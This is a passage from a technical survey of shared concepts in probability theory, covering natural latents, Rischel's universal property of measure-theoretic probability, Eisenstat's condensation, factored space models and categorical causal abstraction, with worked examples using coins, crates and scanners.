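- Λ is a mediator if Λ, φ1, …, φn together are within ε bits of the shortest such description of all the data.
- Λ′ is redundant if, for each i separately, Λ′ and some extra input are within ε′ bits of the shortest such description of xi.

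Let K(Λ′|Λ) be the length of the shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ. The post proves that, up to a constant factor, it is at most

ε + ε′ + log K(x1, …, xn).

Short programs can therefore convert either of two natural latents over the same data into the other. If the reasoners use different computers, the length of a program that lets one computer simulate the other adds to the errors.

A reader commented that the post lacks a rigorous example, but we can construct one by giving the crates very long labels. Suppose every xi begins with the same random string s of a million bits and continues with its own random string ri. Let Λ be a program that contains s and appends its input. The shortest description of all the data must contain s once and every ri, so Λ mediates. The shortest description of a single xi also contains s, so Λ is redundant. The logarithm in the bound is only a few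 dozen bits unless the data are enormous, so any other mediator must contain almost all of s. The theorem is uninformative for the single-letter labels of the original crates, because one bit is smaller than the error.

The post tries to sort several kinds of drink into groups so that each group has its own natural latent and different groups are independent. If such a sorting exists, it is unique up to the approximations, because drinks that share information must be in the same group and independent drinks must be in different ones. The reasoners can then find the same groups without communicating. The post doesn't show that real drinks can be sorted this way, and it relies on shared background knowledge to make the structure simple enough.

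The proof follows Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams, but the theorem is new because the rules for rewriting the diagrams need new proofs. Some of these rules now have errors that grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Current Markov categories don't directly cover this theorem. Treating each string as a state fails because a fixed string is a deterministic state, and in a positive Markov category a deterministic output is independent of everything else. A constant would then mediate between any two strings, even if both began with the same million bits. Giving each string x the weight 2^(−K(x)) also fails, because these weights add up to less than 1, which violates the rule about discarding outputs. Finally, the axioms require exact equality, but the complexity of a pair matches, only up to a logarithmic error, the complexity of one string plus that of the other given the first.

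### What a fair coin determines

With so many other settings available, we might ask whether there is anything special about ordinary probability. Rischel (2025), in *The Universal Property of Measure-Theoretic Probability*, answers this by characterising BorelStoch without mentioning measures or real numbers. The theorem concerns Markov categories with four properties:

- *Countable case distinctions.* We can combine countably many objects into one object with separate cases, and a deterministic arrow into it divides its source into the same cases.
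- *Complements.* If we can single out part of an object, we can also single out the rest. Rischel calls such categories Boolean.
- *Countable Kolmogorov products.*
- *A fair coin.* This is a state with two outcomes that doesn't change when we swap them. If we toss it twice, swapping "heads then tails" with "tails then heads" doesn't change anything either.

BorelStoch has all four properties, and there is essentially one way to map it into each other category that has them while preserving this structure. Category theorists therefore call BorelStoch *initial* among the categories with these properties.

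A category of this kind can have only one fair coin, so adding the coin involves no arbitrary choice. Suppose it had two, and we tossed them independently and recorded whether the results differed. Whatever the first coin shows, the second is equally likely to match it or not, so the record has the same distribution as the second coin. By the same argument, it has the same distribution as the first, so the two coins are equal.

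With Kolmogorov products, we can toss the coin infinitely often, and every random function in BorelStoch is an ordinary measurable function that takes the sequence of tosses as an extra input. Ruiyuan Chen had already proved that there is essentially one way to map the measurable functions into such a category. Since the coin is also unique, the mapping of the random functions is determined too. The hard part of Rischel's proof is showing that different ways of producing the same random function always give the same arrow in C.

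We can also show that no two different random functions become equal in C unless C is degenerate, meaning that "true" and "false" are equal in it. If two random functions differ, then for some input they give some event different probabilities p and q. If they became equal in C, then coins with biases p and q would too, and so would infinite sequences of their tosses. But the test "is the limiting frequency p?" gives "true" for the first sequence and "false" for the second, so "true" and "false" would be equal in C. Every non-degenerate category on Rischel's list therefore contains a faithful copy of BorelStoch, including its real-valued probabilities.

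SetMulti shows why the Kolmogorov products matter. In SetMulti, a fair coin is the arrow "heads or tails", and so is every biased coin that can land either way. For finite sets, we can turn probabilities into possibilities by keeping only the outcomes with positive probability. This doesn't work for a uniformly distributed real number, because each single value has probability 0. We can always remove another value from the set of possible values without changing any probabilities, so there is no smallest such set.

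Rischel describes finite probability similarly, proving that FinStoch is initial among Markov categories with finite case distinctions, a fair coin and iterability. Iterability requires exactly one outcome distribution for every infinite procedure in which we toss the coin, stop with the first result if it lands heads, and otherwise continue to the next step. In SetMulti, the equations for such a procedure can have several solutions, so SetMulti isn't iterable.

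Of the four properties in the main theorem, complements are the most restrictive. They fail in many categories of continuous random functions, because a test for membership in a set usually jumps at the set's boundary. Rischel points out that conditioning causes similar jumps. Suppose we toss a fair coin and draw a number uniformly from [0, ½] if it lands heads, or from [0, 1] if it lands tails. The conditional probability of heads is 2/3 if the number is below ½ and 0 if it is above. It is hard to have conditionals without complements, though Rischel doesn't claim that conditionals imply complements.

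The definition of a natural latent consists of equations between arrows, so the theorem implies that every natural latent in BorelStoch, such as the limiting frequency of a coin, is still natural in each category C on Rischel's list. The guarantee that a natural latent translates from every mediator doesn't carry over automatically, because C may contain mediators that don't come from BorelStoch. To cover those, we would still have to check that C is causal, which is not one of the four properties.

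## Condensation, factored spaces and maps between causal models

The three crates labelled (A, B), (A, C) and (B, C) have no natural latent, because no crate has all three letters. Other accounts of shared concepts start from different material, such as groups of observables, a set of independent factors, or a causal graph.

### Filing information where it is needed

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) allows a separate latent for every group of observables. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched. If we copy a fact into two notebooks, the clerk fetches it twice for a visitor whose questions call for both. If we tag a notebook with too many questions, the clerk fetches it for visitors who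 don't need it.

Formally, every non-empty group G of observables has a latent Y_G, which may be constant. We call G the latent's *scope*. Each observable must be a function of the latents whose scope contains it. To answer a question about a group Q, we fetch every latent whose scope overlaps Q. The *conditioned score* is the number of bits this takes:

score(Q) = Σ H(Y_G | all latents whose scope contains G and more),

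where the sum covers every G that overlaps Q. We can condition on the latents with larger scopes because anyone who fetches Y_G also fetches them. The score is never less than H(X_Q), the entropy of the observables in the question. If the two are equal for every Q, the latents form a *perfect condensation*.

For the original two crates, we can compare three ways of filing the labels:

| What we file | Cost of crate 1 | Cost of crate 2 | Cost of both |
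| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S under both crates, and each mark under its own | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| each whole label under its own crate | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| the whole first label under both crates, and N2 under the second | 2 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| *Entropy of the labels* | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

Only the first condensation is perfect. The crates with three letters also have a perfect condensation. We file each letter under the pair of crates that show it, so a question about one crate takes 2 bits to answer and any other question takes 3.

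To see what perfection requires, let L_Q be all the latents we fetch for Q. Since they determine the observables in Q,

score(Q) − H(X_Q) = [score(Q) − H(L_Q)] + H(L_Q | X_Q).

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latents' joint distribution and a network in which each latent's parents are the latents with larger scopes. The last term is the uncertainty about the latents that remains once we have seen the observables. Neither can be negative, so a perfect score means that both are 0. This matches a theorem of Eisenstat's, which Gillen and Chiang (2026) report in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*. A condensation is perfect exactly when

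- each latent is a function of every single observable in its scope, and
- the latents fit the network in which each latent's parents are those with larger scopes.

### What two good condensations share

Eisenstat's agreement theorem compares two perfect condensations of the same observables, Alice's and Bob's. For any scope G, each condensation has a combined variable made up of Y_G and all the latents whose scope contains G. Alice's combined variable and Bob's are functions of each other.

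Individual latents need not match. For example, Alice's latent for the first crate could be the mark N1, while Bob's is whether N1 equals S. Either latent, together with S, determines the whole label, and both scores are perfect, but the two latents are independent fair coins.

The two conditions for perfection are a determinism condition and a network, so we can state them in any Markov category. The agreement theorem then follows from the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Let R be one of Alice's latents, with scope {1, 2, 3}.

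1. R is a function of X1, and X1 is a function of those of Bob's latents whose scope contains 1. The same is true for 2 and for 3.
2. In Bob's network, the latents whose scope contains 1 and those whose scope contains 2 are independent given the latents whose scope contains both. We can generate the shared latents first, and each of the others has all its parents on its own side. The shared latents therefore mediate, so they determine R.
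3. In the same way, these latents and those whose scope contains 3 are independent given the latents whose scope contains all three, which therefore determine R.

The argument takes more steps for larger scopes. It covers each of Alice's latents whose scope contains G, so Bob's combination for G determines Alice's. It requires only causality, so it holds in Stoch, and also in SetMulti, where Alice and Bob know only what is possible. Neither condensation has to be perfect, because Alice's latents need only satisfy the first condition, and Bob's need only satisfy the second and determine the observables. Bob's latents may therefore contain randomness that the observables don't reveal, as a mediator may.

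Gillen and Chiang show that agreement between natural latents is a special case. If we file a natural latent under all the observables, and each observable under itself, we get a perfect condensation. In the other direction, they collect all the latents whose scope contains more than one observable, which gives a mediator that we can compute from all the observables but one, whichever one we leave out. For the crates with three letters, this mediator is the triple (A, B, C), which we found earlier to be the smallest mediator.

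But such a mediator can exist without a perfect condensation. Let X1 and X2 be fair coin tosses, and let X3 record whether they differ. Any two of these determine the third, so the pair (X1, X2) is a mediator of this kind, and every other mediator determines it. In a perfect condensation, a latent shared by two observables would be a function of each. These observables are pairwise independent, so any such latent would be constant. We would then have to encode each observable separately, using 3 bits in total, although 2 bits determine all three. Demski traces such failures to negative *interaction information*, which here is I(X1; X2) − I(X1; X2|X3) = −1 bit, and adds that sometimes even an approximately perfect condensation doesn't exist.

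### When the scores are only close

For repeated tosses of one coin, Demski would file the coin's bias under all the tosses. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, a question about a single toss then takes 1 bit for the bias plus 0.72 bits for the toss given the bias. This total of 1.72 bits exceeds the toss's entropy of 1 bit because seeing one toss leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the bias. A hundred tosses leave almost none, so a question about all of them takes almost no extra bits.

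*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) defines an *almost perfect condensation*, which allows for this. The definition limits the number of latents, requires the network condition to hold approximately, and requires any large enough set of observables from a latent's scope to nearly determine the latent. If the scopes also differ enough from one another, Eisenstat expects the latents of two such condensations to match one to one. If they don't, a small set of Bob's latents should still nearly determine each of Alice's. Eisenstat reports that theorems like these are provable, but gives no exact statements or proofs. Eisenstat's September 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, summarises the main result as an approximate isomorphism between two such sets of latents.

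One of Eisenstat's examples shows why requiring a one-to-one match between latents can be too strict. In a random walk, each step goes up or down by 1 with equal probability. Alice records the position at a time near the middle, then at a time inside each half, and so on. Bob does the same with other times. Each position separates what comes before it from what comes after, so both satisfy the network condition exactly. Their latents record positions at different times, so they don't correspond one to one, but a few of Bob's positions give a good estimate of each of Alice's.

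An axiomatic version can therefore keep the exact conditions and the agreement theorem, but it loses the score, so we can no longer say which of two imperfect condensations is better. For the approximate theorem, we would need to add a measure of error. According to Gillen and Chiang, Eisenstat's general bound allows for information that has leaked into neighbouring latents by letting us recover Alice's concept from a slightly larger set of Bob's concepts.

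Demski also questions the model behind the score because it leaves out the computation needed to answer from the notebooks and assumes that visitors ask several questions at once. If they asked one at a time, we could write out each answer separately, and the score would not reward us for finding what the answers share.

In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) used the score to compare ways of extracting features from small language models. In artificial data with seven planted facts shared between tokens, a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation with a few features from a large set, achieved 86% of the possible saving over storing every token separately. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, did better than the autoencoder on another task, where the shared fact was which of 50 words came first. With four yes-or-no features, coarse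 divisions of the 50 words carry more information than detectors for four single words. Kirchner did not test the agreement theorem, which would require comparing features from two separately trained autoencoders.

### Independence from separate factors

The factored space approach starts with a structure, rather than inferring one from a distribution as condensation does, and identifies the independences that hold for every distribution that fits that structure. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) write a finite sample space as a product of *factors* and consider the distributions that make the factors independent. The approach reworks Garrabrant's earlier *finite factored sets*.

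Every variable is a function of the factors, and its *history* is the smallest set of factors that determines it. If we condition on an event, we also require that the event doesn't link factors inside the history with factors outside it. For example, once we learn that two coins match, the history of the first coin contains both coins. Two variables are *structurally independent* given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories share no factors.

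The main theorem is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are independent given Z in every distribution that makes the factors independent. Checking all such distributions close to a given one is enough, because the condition for independence is a polynomial equation in the probabilities, and a polynomial that is 0 throughout a small region is 0 everywhere.

In the crates example, the factors are S, N1 and N2. The first label's history is {S, N1} and the second's is {S, N2}. Once we know S, the histories shrink to {N1} and {N2}, which are disjoint, so S mediates between the labels however biased the three coins are.

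This criterion also detects the independence that d-separation missed earlier, between the letter S and the mark N1 given the first label. Given the label, both are constant, so their histories are empty. More generally, d-separation always satisfies the intersection rule, but the independences among three copies of one coin toss do not. No network's d-separations can therefore match those independences exactly. Structural independence need not satisfy the rule, so it can represent variables that determine one another.

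Structural independence is designed to exclude independences that hold only for particular probabilities. If U1 and U2 are fair coins, U1 is independent of whether the coins differ, but the two are not structurally independent because both have U1 in their history. The probabilistic independence disappears if U2 lands heads 51% of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues make U1 unfair instead, but that leaves U1 independent of whether the coins differ.

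### Drawing the randomness first

Garrabrant and colleagues can turn any finite Bayesian network into a factored space by giving each variable one factor for every combination of its parents' values. For the printer that copies a letter from a template, we draw two results in advance, one for each letter the template might hold, and the actual template determines which result appears. Once we have drawn the factors, nothing else is random. For the variables in the network, structural independence is equivalent to d-separation.

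Some Markov categories satisfy an axiom called *randomness pushback*, which makes this possible for every arrow. It requires every f: A → X to have the form

f(x|a) = Σ_r ρ(r) g(x|a, r),

where ρ is a state and g is deterministic. The printer construction shows that FinStoch satisfies it. Gauss does because its arrows add independent noise to a linear function, and BorelStoch does because a sequence of coin tosses can supply all the randomness. In SetMulti, we can let r be a rule that picks one allowed output for each input. If we apply the axiom to every box in a network, we get independent sources that feed into deterministic functions, just as in a factored space.

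The axiom guarantees that a choice of sources exists but doesn't determine which one, and histories depend on the choice. Suppose a printer gets either letter wrong one time in ten. We can use a single factor for "right or wrong", or one factor for each template. With a single factor, whether the print is wrong is structurally independent of the template. With one factor for each template, the template determines which factor matters, so the structural independence disappears, although the joint distribution of template and print is the same in both cases.

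We can therefore restate half of the main theorem easily, at least without conditioning. If two variables depend on separate sources, they are independent in any Markov category, by definition. The converse is harder to restate because its proof varies the probabilities and uses a fact about polynomials. Conditioning is also harder because conditional histories refer to individual values of Z, which an object in a general Markov category may not have.

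Once we have a factorisation, every variable has a unique history. But two agents may choose different factorisations, and any distribution fits the trivial factorisation with a single factor. The approach does tell us where to look for a natural latent. The factors that appear in the histories of both X1 and X2 always form a mediator, so they determine every redundant latent. They need not be redundant themselves. For example, the readings of two weather stations both depend on the true temperature, but neither reading reveals it exactly.

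### Maps that respect interventions

The same distribution can also come from different causes. In Alice's model of the crates, the shipment sets both letters. Suppose someone copies the second crate's letter from the first crate instead. Every pair of labels has the same probability as in Alice's model, so the letter is still the natural latent. But if we repaint the first label to show the letter 0 before the copying, the second crate always shows 0, whereas in Alice's model it still shows 0 only half the time. Natural latents can't distinguish these models, but causal abstraction can because it takes a causal graph as given.

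The causal models in Englberger and Dhami's *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* are the structure-preserving maps, or *functors*, introduced earlier. Each functor assigns a random function to every mechanism in a graph. To intervene on a variable, we remove its mechanism and set its value ourselves. The effect of A on B then corresponds to the only diagram from A to B that uses no mechanism twice.

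To relate a detailed model to a coarse one, we match each coarse variable with a group of detailed variables and choose a deterministic map τ from detailed values to coarse ones. The coarse model is an abstraction if both routes through this square give the same result:

```
   detailed A -----> detailed B
       |                 |
      τ_A               τ_B
       |                 |
       v                 v
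    coarse A ------>  coarse B
```

A family of maps that satisfies this condition for every arrow is called a *natural transformation*. Englberger and Dhami's main theorem shows that, for networks of ordinary random functions, the definition is equivalent to a familiar condition on interventions:

P(τ(B) = b | do(A = a)) = P_coarse(b | do(τ(a))).

For example, suppose a scanner reads the letter from a label and is wrong one time in ten. We can forget the mark, because setting the letter to 1 makes the scanner report 1 with probability 0.9 whatever the mark is. If the error rate were 30% for labels with mark 1, the probability would be 0.7 for those labels and 0.9 for the others. "Set the letter to 1" would then have no definite effect once we forgot the mark, and the square would not commute.

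This definition merges values with the same effects. Englberger and Dhami give a second, which merges values whose causes affect them in the same way. Its maps run from coarse values to detailed ones and fill in the missing detail at random. The coarse variable must then be a sufficient statistic for its causes.

They illustrate this with a vote that an advertising campaign tries to influence. We can replace a group of voters with its number of yes votes, even if its members start with different opinions. Suppose two people vote independently, and an advertisement doubles the odds of a yes from each, from 1:1 to 2:1 for the first and from 1:4 to 1:2 for the second. If exactly one votes yes, the probability that it was the first voter is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 without the advertisement and 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8 with it. The number of yes votes therefore contains all the information the votes give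 about whether the advertisement ran.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find that Englberger and Dhami's first definition needs a correction, after which it covers a particularly strict kind of abstraction. In it, every single coarse mechanism has to match a combination of detailed ones. Lorenz and Tull instead start from *queries*, the calculations we want a model to perform, and require the square to commute only for those. They distinguish two directions of translation:

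- A *downward* abstraction turns each coarse query into a detailed one. For the scanner, "what happens if we set the letter?" becomes "what happens if we set the label?"
- An *upward* abstraction turns particular detailed interventions into coarse ones. Setting the label to (1, 0) and setting it to (1, 1) both become "set the letter to 1".

Several earlier definitions of causal abstraction are special cases. The detailed model can even be a quantum circuit, which Lorenz and Tull hope to explain with a classical causal model.

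Real abstractions are rarely exact, so we also need to know how errors build up. Lorenz and Tull cite a 2021 paper by Rischel and Weichwald that uses enriched categories to study how bounds on these errors behave when we compose abstractions. With total variation distance, the simplest such bound follows from the triangle inequality. If the squares between a detailed and an intermediate model commute up to ε, and those between the intermediate and a coarse model commute up to δ, then the combined squares commute up to ε + δ.

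Causal abstraction needs the least translation of the three accounts, because its exact definition uses only diagrams and deterministic arrows and so makes sense in every Markov category. But the definition doesn't yield a shared concept. Every model is an abstraction of itself, and a model in which each variable has only one value is an abstraction of every model, because discarding an output is the same as discarding the input. In the scanner example, keeping the whole label, keeping only the letter and keeping nothing are all valid abstractions.

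We get uniqueness back if we keep the scanner's report in full. Two labels can then share a coarse value only if setting either one gives the same distribution of reports. Merging all such labels gives the coarsest description of the cause, which here is the letter. We found the smallest mediating function of one observable by the same method, except that we compared the predictions from seeing each value instead of the effects of setting it.
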